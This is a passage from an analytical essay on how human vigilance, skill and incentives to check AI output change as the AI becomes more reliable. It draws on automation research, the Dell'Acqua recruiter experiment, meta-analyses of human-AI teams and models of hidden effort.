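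Organizations also tend to give a better system more of the job. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined how people perform as the degree of automation rises, that is, as the machine does more of the work of gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when the automation failed. These losses were worst when the machine went from analyzing information to choosing the action.

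In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers, reported a similar tradeoff, and considered how far it applies to office work. They noted that most of the research concerned physical control tasks, often in emergencies. An office reviewer can usually stop and think, so a late response is less dangerous than in a car, but a failure can also go unnoticed for much longer.

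### How much monitoring is enough

People are complacent when they monitor a system less than they should. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that researchers can't call people complacent without a standard for how often they should check. A person with several tasks can't watch one of them all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. It also makes sense to check a system less often if it rarely fails.

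A simple calculation shows how this works. Let c be the cost of one look, λ the number of faults per minute, L the harm a fault does for each minute it goes unnoticed, and τ the number of minutes between looks. A fault goes unnoticed for τ/2 minutes on average, so:

cost per minute = c/τ + λLτ/2

This is lowest when

τ = √(2c / λL)

Suppose checking a system once is as bad as leaving a fault unnoticed for one minute. If a fault occurs every 50 minutes on average, the best plan is to check every 10 minutes. If the system improves to one fault every 200 minutes, it is best to check every 20 minutes.

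The person now checks every 20 minutes instead of every 10, so each fault goes unnoticed for an average of 10 minutes instead of 5. But only 5 faults now occur in 1,000 minutes of work, down from 20, and total harm falls from 100 units to 50. It would have fallen to 25 if the person had kept checking every 10 minutes, so the less frequent checks offset a third of the possible reduction in harm. A researcher who measured only how quickly the person noticed each fault would wrongly conclude that the person had become careless.

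*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated a benchmark of this kind for the flight simulation and found that the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. A short deadline for catching faults can have this effect. If every fault disappears after ten seconds, looking every ten seconds catches them all, and looking half as often catches half as many. It is then worth looking either every ten seconds or not at all.

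Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the benchmark showed that people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, so the objection does not explain away their poor results. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made it less so.

The calculation of how often to check, like Lijo's rule for when to stop checking, assumes that people know how often the system fails. Someone who checks less often is slower to notice when the failure rate changes. A level of checking that is right for an insurer's current model can be too low after the next update.

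### Skills that fade without practice

Attention can recover quickly after a scare, but a faded skill takes longer to rebuild. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The operator of an automated plant is needed mainly when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the work takes the most skill. The rest of the time, the automation does the work that would have kept the operator in practice.

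Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience. The insurer's current clerks may recognize a wrong refusal because they used to decide claims themselves. A clerk who joins after the model arrives may read every letter carefully and still miss a wrong refusal.

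Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They warn that people who use agents while learning a task may never develop the judgment to supervise it. Their position paper relies on other researchers' studies, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

Short periods of automation seem to do little harm. In another experiment reported by Parasuraman and colleagues in 1992, 24 young adults repeatedly worked ten minutes by hand, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten minutes by hand again. Their performance did not drop significantly when they went back to manual control.

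The evidence that people lose skills comes mostly from longer or heavier use of automation. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several examples. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than a control group on exams without it, and doctors who had used AI assistance in colonoscopies for 12 weeks found fewer growths when they worked without it. Airline pilots who relied on autopilot kept most of their hand-flying skill but became worse at tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation. This suggests that reviewers could lose skill too, because their work consists almost entirely of judgment.

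### A model of skill and delegation

Park and colleagues turned this process into a mathematical model. H is human capability and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which happens only on the work people still do themselves. Learning is slow for someone with little skill and levels off as skill approaches its maximum. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows a person with no skill to start learning again. The second term represents forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The parameters α and β set the rates of learning and forgetting.

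Delegation changes according to

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's capability and H is people's own skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K > H) and when others are delegating, and γ and δ set the strength of these two influences, respectively. The two equations form a loop in which a better AI leads people to delegate more, they practice less, and their skill falls, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

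Park and colleagues estimated α = 0.013 and β = 0.004 from school mathematics scores. Using these values in the first equation alone, someone who always delegates a quarter of their work eventually settles at about 90% of full capability. The figure falls to 70% for someone who always delegates half and to 14% for someone who always delegates three quarters.

In simulations of 100 people using both equations, average capability stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and to 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues place a critical threshold at about K = 0.85. Greater reliability made the loss worse. At K = 0.90, capability settled at 0.127 if the AI was always available. It settled at 0.346 if the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, because each outage forced people to practise.

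The match with real cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because Park and colleagues calculated the forgetting rate in each of the four fields from a single observed decline. The students' scores were 17% lower after four sessions, so β = −ln(1 − 0.17) / 4, or about 0.047 per session. With that rate, the model reproduces the 17% decline exactly, but it would have reproduced any other figure too, whatever the cause of the decline. Park and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the rate from one point in time leaves no data to test the model.

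The school scores are a better test. With three parameters, the model accounted for about 95% of the variation in 102 national results from 15 countries. But Park and colleagues used the spread of internet access as a proxy for delegation, and many other things changed in those countries over the same two decades. They acknowledge that the data cannot establish a cause. The test also used only the first equation, which took delegation as an input, so it did not test the loop that produces the threshold.

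Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and name two findings that would support it. The first is a sudden drop in human skill as AI improves, rather than the gradual decline that ordinary forgetting would produce. The second is that people who have lost most of their skill fail to regain it after the AI is taken away. Testing either would require following the same people long enough to see their skills change.

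## Experiments that vary the quality of the AI

The most direct way to test whether a better AI makes people less vigilant is to randomly assign people better or worse AIs and compare their decisions. The flight-simulator studies came close, but their participants only had to notice faults that the automation had missed. In office work, an AI often recommends an answer, and a person with some skill at the task decides whether to accept it. That person can catch the AI's mistakes, but can also overrule it when it is right.

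### The recruiter experiment

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing platform and gave each of them 44 job applications. They had to decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

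Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs. The weaker AI was right about 75% of the time, the good AI about 85%, and the perfect AI always. The instructions stated how accurate each recruiter's AI was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results cover the remaining 32 applications, which recruiters judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

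| | No AI | Weaker AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the good AI followed it more often than those with the weaker AI and spent 38% less time on each application, a statistically clear difference. However, they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, while those with the weaker AI took ten seconds longer than those with no AI. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, and the number of clicks did not differ significantly between the good and weaker AIs.

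Recruiters with the weaker AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the good AI. Dell'Acqua attributes this mainly to the experienced recruiters, who made up 72% of the sample. Among them, the weaker AI raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the good AI by 1.0. Among the less experienced, the weaker AI raised it by 0.4 points and the good AI by 2.5. The experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI, which fits Dell'Acqua's view that they were more likely to think for themselves. But this is weak evidence about experience, because the margins of error in these subgroups are larger than most of the differences.

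Dell'Acqua also writes that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. The results hardly support this, since these recruiters' advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second.

### A model of when people check

Dell'Acqua's paper includes a mathematical model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions. The AI gives each applicant a score, s, between 0 and 1. The probability density of the score is a·s^(a−1) for good applicants and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for the others, where a is the AI's precision. When a = 1, both groups' scores have the same distribution, so the AI is useless. As a increases, good applicants' scores cluster near 1 and the others' near 0.

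If half of the applicants are good, the probability that an applicant with score s is good is

P(good | s) = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

The posterior is the probability the recruiter assigns to the applicant being good after seeing the score. A correct decision gives the recruiter a payoff of 1. Checking reveals for certain whether the applicant is good but subtracts C from the payoff, where C is less than one half. A recruiter who doesn't check follows the AI. If the posterior is 0.95, for example, the chance of being wrong is 0.05, so checking is worthwhile only if C is less than 0.05. In general, the recruiter checks only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C.

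A more precise AI pushes more posteriors outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer applicants. Let s* be the score at which the posterior equals C. The share of wrong decisions is then (s*)^a, and the AI's accuracy on its own is 1 − 2^(−a). With C = 0.1, the model gives these results:

| AI's accuracy alone | Applicants checked | Correct decisions | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.900 |
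| 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.910 |
| 85% | 49% | 98.4% | 0.935 |
| 95% | 16% | 99.1% | 0.975 |
| 99% | 3% | 99.8% | 0.995 |

As the AI improves from useless to fairly good, accuracy falls, because the recruiter stops checking faster than the AI stops making mistakes. Accuracy then rises again as the AI gets better still. The recruiter is never worse off with a better AI, because they save more in effort than they lose in accuracy. The last column, which is the value of correct decisions minus the recruiter's effort, therefore increases with every row. Any loss falls on an employer who cares about accuracy and doesn't share in the saved effort, a problem that contract theory studies.

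The U shape depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the right answer, which is why people with a useless AI make perfect decisions in the model. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and expects a J-shaped curve without it, with accuracy dipping at first as the AI improves but ending up higher than it started. In the experiment, recruiters without AI were right only 72.3% of the time. People at that skill level can improve on an AI that is right 85% of the time only if they know when to trust themselves over it.

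In the experiment, recruiters with the perfect AI went against it in about 15% of their decisions and were wrong every time. This contradicts another implication of the model, that people who underrate an AI make better decisions because extra checking can't do harm.

### How strong the accuracy result is

In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins drew a comparison that most accounts of the experiment omit. He calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the good AI, and the results tables support these figures. But the good AI was right about 85% of the time on its own, so recruiters who used it were about ten points less accurate than the AI alone. Collins advised taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than trying to keep them vigilant.

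The published percentages also allow a rough estimate of how often recruiters were right to overrule the AI. Those with the good AI overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applications. Their accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 85% for the AI alone, so they must have replaced about 18 right answers with wrong ones and corrected about 8 mistakes. That means they caught about 8 of the AI's 15 errors, a detection rate of about 0.5. By the same calculation, recruiters with the weaker AI overruled 23 right answers and caught 24 of its 25 errors.

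A detection rate of 24 in 25 is hard to believe for people who get more than a quarter of applications wrong unaided, and the percentages behind it are only approximate. The fall in detection was probably smaller than this suggests. Recruiters in both groups also turned many right answers into wrong ones, and the formula for the residual error rate, p × (1 − d), leaves out these added errors.

Collins also objected that the good and weaker AIs came with different descriptions. According to the instructions, the good AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that these words affected recruiters more than the percentages did. Recruiters could not have learned much about quality from the eight practice applications, since the weaker AI would get about six right and the good one about seven. The experiment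 may therefore reflect people's response to a more favorable description as much as their response to a better AI.

The evidence that the two groups differed in accuracy is also statistically weak. If both AIs had been equally helpful, chance alone would produce a gap in correct decisions as large as the one observed about half the time. For accuracy weighted by confidence, that figure is 5 or 6%, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusts for, and the usual threshold for significance is 5%. Collins understood that the preregistration, the plan filed before the experiment, highlighted the confidence-weighted measure, but he could not check because the plan was under embargo. Dell'Acqua writes that both measures were preregistered.

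Collins doubted that the accuracy result would replicate but was more optimistic about the results for time and effort. Popular accounts have been less cautious. In 2026, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* called the results "clear and striking". In a passage Collins quotes from *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but the paper's estimates show them making slightly better ones.

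The results better support the more modest conclusion that most of the AI's improvement in accuracy did not lead to more correct decisions. The good AI was ten points more accurate than the weaker one, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about four points in correct decisions to a gain of about two.

### Later experiments

No direct replication of the recruiter experiment seems to have been published. Experiments that varied the quality of the AI in other tasks generally haven't found that a better AI makes the joint result worse.

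In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of an old television game show and guessed which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw the guesses of an AI that was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and could change their answers. The 60% AI made participants more accurate than they had been alone, whether or not they knew how accurate it was. The 20% AI made them less accurate unless they were told how accurate it was. Participants answered before they saw the AI's guesses, so it had little chance to reduce their effort.

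Two experiments by the economist Ali Merali used 13 language models of different ages and sizes. One, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks. With a model trained using ten times as much computing power, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations.

The second experiment, which has the same main title (Merali, 2025, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*), involved more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of model progress cut task time by 8%, and access to AI improved quality. The models' own work got better as they got larger, but the quality of people's work with them stayed flat. Merali explains this by saying that people aimed for a fixed standard and stopped once they reached it. This resembles Lijo's rule for when to stop checking, under which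 the whole improvement goes into saved time. The pay scheme may have contributed, because a grade of 5 out of 7 already earned the full bonus.

People can adjust to an AI's quality only if they can learn what it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, they came to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants followed the always-wrong chatbot at least as often as the always-right one.

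Trust in the chatbots tended to start high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. The insurer's clerks rarely find out about the errors they miss. If they respond as the participants did, they might check a good model and a poor one about equally carefully, and change how much they check mainly because of what the vendor or their manager says about an upgrade.

### When people and AI do worse together

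*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people working alone, an AI working alone, and people working with the AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

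The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one of the studies, the AIs were right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

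These studies mostly predate current language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But an update limited to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found the shortfall again. It used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured how the AI did on its own. Results varied widely between studies, and the human checks on the agents' work were small.

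A better AI can still improve the joint result. In both meta-analyses, AI helped people most when it performed better than they did. As an AI overtakes the people using it, their combined performance can keep improving while falling further behind what the AI could do alone.

Whether people catch the AI's mistakes matters more for oversight, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgment is needed most. AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right but brought no statistically significant improvement on those it got wrong. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI assistance gave teams verifying published research no measurable advantage, and that assisted teams detected fewer major errors.

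The value of assistance also changes as people improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in one round of experiments to 82.7% in a later one. In the later round, the form of assistance that had helped most in the earlier round no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's judgments and confidence made them less accurate.

### Effort and accuracy

The recruiter experiment could not show whether reduced effort kept accuracy down. A fact-checking experiment separates effort from accuracy more clearly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people online to judge whether statements were true. Participants could search the web and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI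 gave a probability of 50%.

This reduction in effort did little damage. In a second stage, participants who could see the AI's estimates put in roughly a tenth less effort than those who could not, but they were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.9%. More precise estimates led to more accurate decisions, in contrast to Dell'Acqua's result. When the AI was confident, participants did worse than it did, mainly because they relied too much on their own findings. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

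They also predicted what would happen with a much better AI. Replacing GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access raises the AI's own accuracy from 73.3% to 86.4%. The predicted accuracy of people who see its estimates and make the final decision rises about two thirds as much, from 74.1% to 83.0%. They go from being 0.8 points more accurate than the AI alone to 3.4 points less accurate. The prediction assumes that people would respond to a given estimate the same way whichever model it came from, so it leaves out any further loss of vigilance as they come to trust the new model.

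There is fairly good evidence that people put in less effort when an AI seems more reliable. Recruiters spent less time on the task with good AI than with weaker AI, and fact-checkers spent less time on confident estimates than on uncertain ones. Compared with working without AI, the reduction was small for fact-checkers and undetectable for recruiters. These were short sessions of paid work, so they provide little evidence of what happens after months with the same model, or after a manager cuts the number of reviewers.

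The evidence that a better AI makes joint decisions less accurate is weak and rests mainly on one borderline result. Much stronger evidence shows that joint decisions improve less than the AI does. But an organization can't infer from this that its staff have stopped checking. In both the recruiter and the fact-checking experiments, much of the shortfall came from people who checked the AI's output and then overruled it when it was right.

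## Why checking costs more to motivate when errors are rare

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter checks less as the AI improves. An employer usually can't fix this by paying people for checking, because it can't see whether they have checked. The insurer's manager can learn from an audit or a complaint whether a letter was right. But if the model drafted it correctly, a clerk who read every line and a clerk who approved it unopened hand in the same letter. Economists call this a hidden-effort problem, and the usual remedy is to pay for good results, which works badly when the results are nearly always good even without checking.

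### A bonus for correct letters

Suppose the insurer pays a clerk a bonus R for each letter that goes out correct. The clerk chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the detection rate. Effort costs the clerk e²/2 per letter, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same two assumptions as an illustration.

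The residual error rate is p(1 − e), so the clerk's expected payoff per letter is

R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

Differentiating with respect to e gives Rp − e, so the clerk does best to choose

e = Rp

Extra care can earn the clerk a bonus only when the model is wrong, so the expected reward for it falls as p falls. To keep effort at 0.5, the insurer must set R = 0.5/p. The table also shows what happens if the bonus stays at 9, just enough to make a clerk catch nine in ten of the old model's errors.

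| Model error rate (p) | Bonus needed for e = 0.5 | Effort if the bonus stays at 9 | Wrong letters per 1,000 at that effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 2% | 25 | 0.18 | 16.4 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.045 | 4.8 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.009 | 1.0 |

Half effort costs the clerk 0.125 per letter in every row, but the bonus needed to motivate it rises from 5 to 500 as errors become rarer. If the insurer keeps the bonus at 9 when it switches from the 10% model to the 2% model, wrong letters rise from 10 to about 16 per thousand, an offset of 180%. This happens even though the clerk knows how good the model is and makes no mistake in deciding how much to check.

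### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon said the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, a rational firm may avoid paying that price by limiting or delaying its use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when people and AI working together would give the best outcome.

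The insurer's bonus scheme can produce all three. Suppose that, in the same units as the bonus, a wrong letter costs the insurer 1,000 and staff could write correct letters by hand for 15 each.

With the 10% model, the insurer does best to pay a bonus of 10, which makes the clerk check with full effort and catch every error, for a total cost of 10 per letter. With the 2% model, full effort would take a bonus of 50, so sending letters unread and losing 20 per letter to errors is cheaper. The insurer would therefore rather keep the 10% model, and if it could get only the 2% model, it would go back to writing letters by hand. With the 0.5% model, unread letters cost only 5 each, so the insurer does best to stop checking.

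The waste is clearest with the 2% model. Full effort would cost the clerk 0.5 per letter and save the insurer 20, but the insurer would have to pay 50 for that effort because it can't see it. In this example, the insurer prefers the 10% model to any model with an error rate between 1% and 10%. Below 1%, it does better with the AI alone, so a firm that rejects a somewhat better model may still have good reason to adopt a much better one.

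A firm can also redesign the job to require little care. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier to produce but helps less with the extra effort that reliable work takes. Requiring careful work then becomes more expensive, and firms may replace well-paid jobs with low-wage, low-effort ones, even when the well-paid jobs create more total value. In some cases, both the workers and the firm are worse off.

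### How general the result is

Yin and colleagues proved two results about pay that depends only on whether outputs are correct. The first covers linear schemes, such as a fixed bonus for each correct output, whether all outputs are checked or only a random sample. To keep effort above a given level, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. The second covers every accuracy-based scheme, including bonuses for reaching a target and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. If the worker is indifferent to risk, required pay grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. This lower bound also grows without limit as p approaches zero, but much more slowly. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold and its logarithm only threefold. To avoid both results, Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, which reward workers for catching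 planted errors.

The proofs assume that the worker is rational, knows p, puts the same effort into every task, and can never receive negative pay. The second proof also requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every value of p. An employer that rewrites its rule whenever the model improves avoids that restriction, which makes a large difference in theory.

Suppose the insurer uses the 0.1% model and pays 824 for every batch of 1,000 letters without an error. A clerk who is indifferent to risk again does best with an effort of 0.5, and the insurer pays about 0.5 per letter on average instead of 500. The scheme works because the model will probably make at least one error in 1,000 letters, so the clerk's care affects the chance of earning the bonus. However, the insurer would need to find every error in the batch, and a clerk who worked exactly as agreed would still miss the bonus about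 39% of the time.

Fines change the result too. If a clerk pays 500 for each error missed with the 0.1% model, they again choose an effort of 0.5. The expected fine is only 0.25 per letter, and it would be the same for any p if the fine were proportional to 1/p. A wage of 0.375 per letter would cover the expected fine plus 0.125 for the effort, leaving the clerk no worse off than without the job. The difficulty is that a clerk who handles 1,000 letters a month would earn 375 and owe 500 for a single missed error.

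The assumption of equal effort matters when people can tell where errors are likely to be. If a fifth of the letters contain 60% of the 2% model's errors, the error rate among those letters is 6%. A bonus of 8.3 on those letters is enough to motivate an effort of 0.5, compared with 25 if errors could be anywhere. For the same reason, Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Easier inspection also helps. In the simple case, a tool that cut the clerk's cost of effort to a fifth would exactly cancel the effect of p falling from 10% to 2%.

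### When workers choose what to delegate

The insurer's clerk can't choose whether to use the model, but many workers can. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and who then decides how much effort to put into checking the AI's output. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and how well they spot the AI's errors.

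A worker's best choice is always to do every task manually, delegate every task without checking, or delegate every task with some checking. For a given amount of checking, each extra task the worker delegates changes their payoff by the same amount, so they do best to delegate everything or nothing, and a very small difference in ability can determine which.

In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. If manual work takes 1 unit of effort, a worker with a checking ability of 0.35 on the paper's scale does everything by hand, while one with an ability of 0.36 delegates everything and catches about 35% of the AI's errors. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual, because the best amount of checking rises from zero as ability increases. The jump away from manual work also becomes smoother if delegation gets increasingly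 difficult as the delegated share grows.

A better AI can make such a worker less valuable to the institution. In the example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The institution gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure, and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The figures below are for a worker who is equally efficient by hand but poor at checking, with an ability of 0.1.

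| | Value to the worker | Value to the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Unchecked delegation, AI right 65% of the time | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Unchecked delegation, AI right 70% of the time | 3.8 | 6.2 |

With the weaker AI, the worker prefers manual work. When the AI improves, they switch to unchecked delegation, and their value to the institution falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The worker knows how accurate the AI is and chooses what is best for them, so this is not automation bias.

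The loss depends on the worker and the institution having different stakes, because a worker with the same payoffs as the institution would never delegate in a way that hurt it. It also depends on the AI being less accurate than the worker. In this model, once the AI succeeds at least as often as the worker and costs less to use, delegation can't leave the institution worse off than manual work. The result therefore applies best to an AI that has just become good enough for workers to want to delegate to it.

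Huang and colleagues also fitted their model to data on a clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI, the clinician got them all right in 15 cases and spent about a third less time. They offer this as an illustration, and a difference of two cases is far too small to test the model.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited capacity among projects to maximize total output. A better AI lets the worker spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. Total output rises as long as the worker judges the AI's ability correctly. If the worker overestimates it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. A rational worker avoids this loss in Qi and Wang's model because they want the output itself, whereas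 the worker in Huang's model bears the effort and only part of the consequences.

The ability to check may also become more expensive to maintain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a model, from earlier work by Singh and colleagues, in which people keep their skill by dealing with the AI's failures. The share of cases they must work on themselves to stay equally skilled is

share = g / (fp + g)

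where f is the rate at which they learn from failures and g the rate at which they forget. If g is a hundredth of f, the share is 9% when the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% when it fails in 0.1%. But this depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct work. If a correct case teaches them even a tenth as much as a failure, the shares are 5% and 9%.

### Duty, liability and reputation

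People also check for reasons other than pay. A clerk may care about customers, worry about their reputation or fear a lawsuit. Let F be what a missed error costs the clerk for all these reasons. Let v be the satisfaction the clerk gets from each unit of careful checking, whether or not it finds anything. The clerk's best effort is then

e = v + (R + F)p

Like the bonus, fear of liability and concern for customers motivate checking less as errors become rare, because they matter only when there is an error to miss. Pride in careful work does not depend on p, so a clerk with a high v will keep checking even a very good model.

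That pride may depend on how the organization uses the AI. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey suggested that a firm might leave decisions to people even when the AI would decide better, because authority motivates them to pay attention. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wu and others which found that working with AI often improves performance but can undermine intrinsic motivation. If so, v could fall when the organization adopts the AI.

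Holstein and colleagues also tested whether pay changes how much people rely on an AI. They had 180 people identify objects in distorted images. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves instead of accepting the AI's answer. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving an image themselves, but only when the AI was unsure. The third scheme reduced overreliance and improved joint performance, while the second led people to pursue the bonus at the expense of performance. This is good evidence that people respond to such incentives, but the experimenters could see whether participants had solved an image themselves, which an employer with a hidden-effort problem can't.

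Lawyers offer some field evidence on the other motives. They have a professional duty to the court, can face personal penalties, and can discover an invented case by looking it up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case listed in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, lawyers submitted cases ChatGPT had made up, and the court imposed a $5,000 fine. Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, told AFP that the credibility of a lawyer caught this way is "in tatters", though some still win their case.

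These penalties have not stopped the problem. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* notes that it has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026, the database listed 2,184. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

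These counts can't show whether lawyers check less than they used to, because they don't include the number of filings prepared with AI. Wider use of AI, or closer scrutiny by judges, would raise the count even if each lawyer checked as carefully as before. The database also leaves out lawyers who checked because they feared a penalty. It does show that duty, liability and reputation are not enough to make every lawyer look up a citation.

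The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. If one unchecked brief in a hundred contained an invented case, and every such brief drew a $5,000 fine, the fines would add an average of only $50 to the cost of not checking a brief. That may be less than the lawyer's time spent checking is worth. Some penalties are much heavier. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other ethical violations.

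Courts could also hold the AI's maker liable for part of the harm. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, study how to divide liability between the maker, which chooses the AI's accuracy, and the user who relies on it. In the clerk's formula, moving liability from the user to the maker lowers F. If the rule also encourages the maker to build a more accurate AI, p could fall too, further weakening the user's reason to check it.

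## Oversight spending and model quality as substitutes or complements

A clerk decides how carefully to read a letter, but a manager decides how many hours of reading the insurer pays for. Even if clerks needed no extra motivation to check when errors are rare, the manager would have good reason to pay for less checking when the model improves. The size of the cut depends on what else changes along with the model, and sometimes the manager should pay for more checking instead.

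### The budget for one letter

Suppose the insurer now uses its model for house-fire claims, where a wrong letter costs $10,000. It pays for m minutes of checking per letter, at c per minute. The detection rate is

d = 1 − e^(−am)

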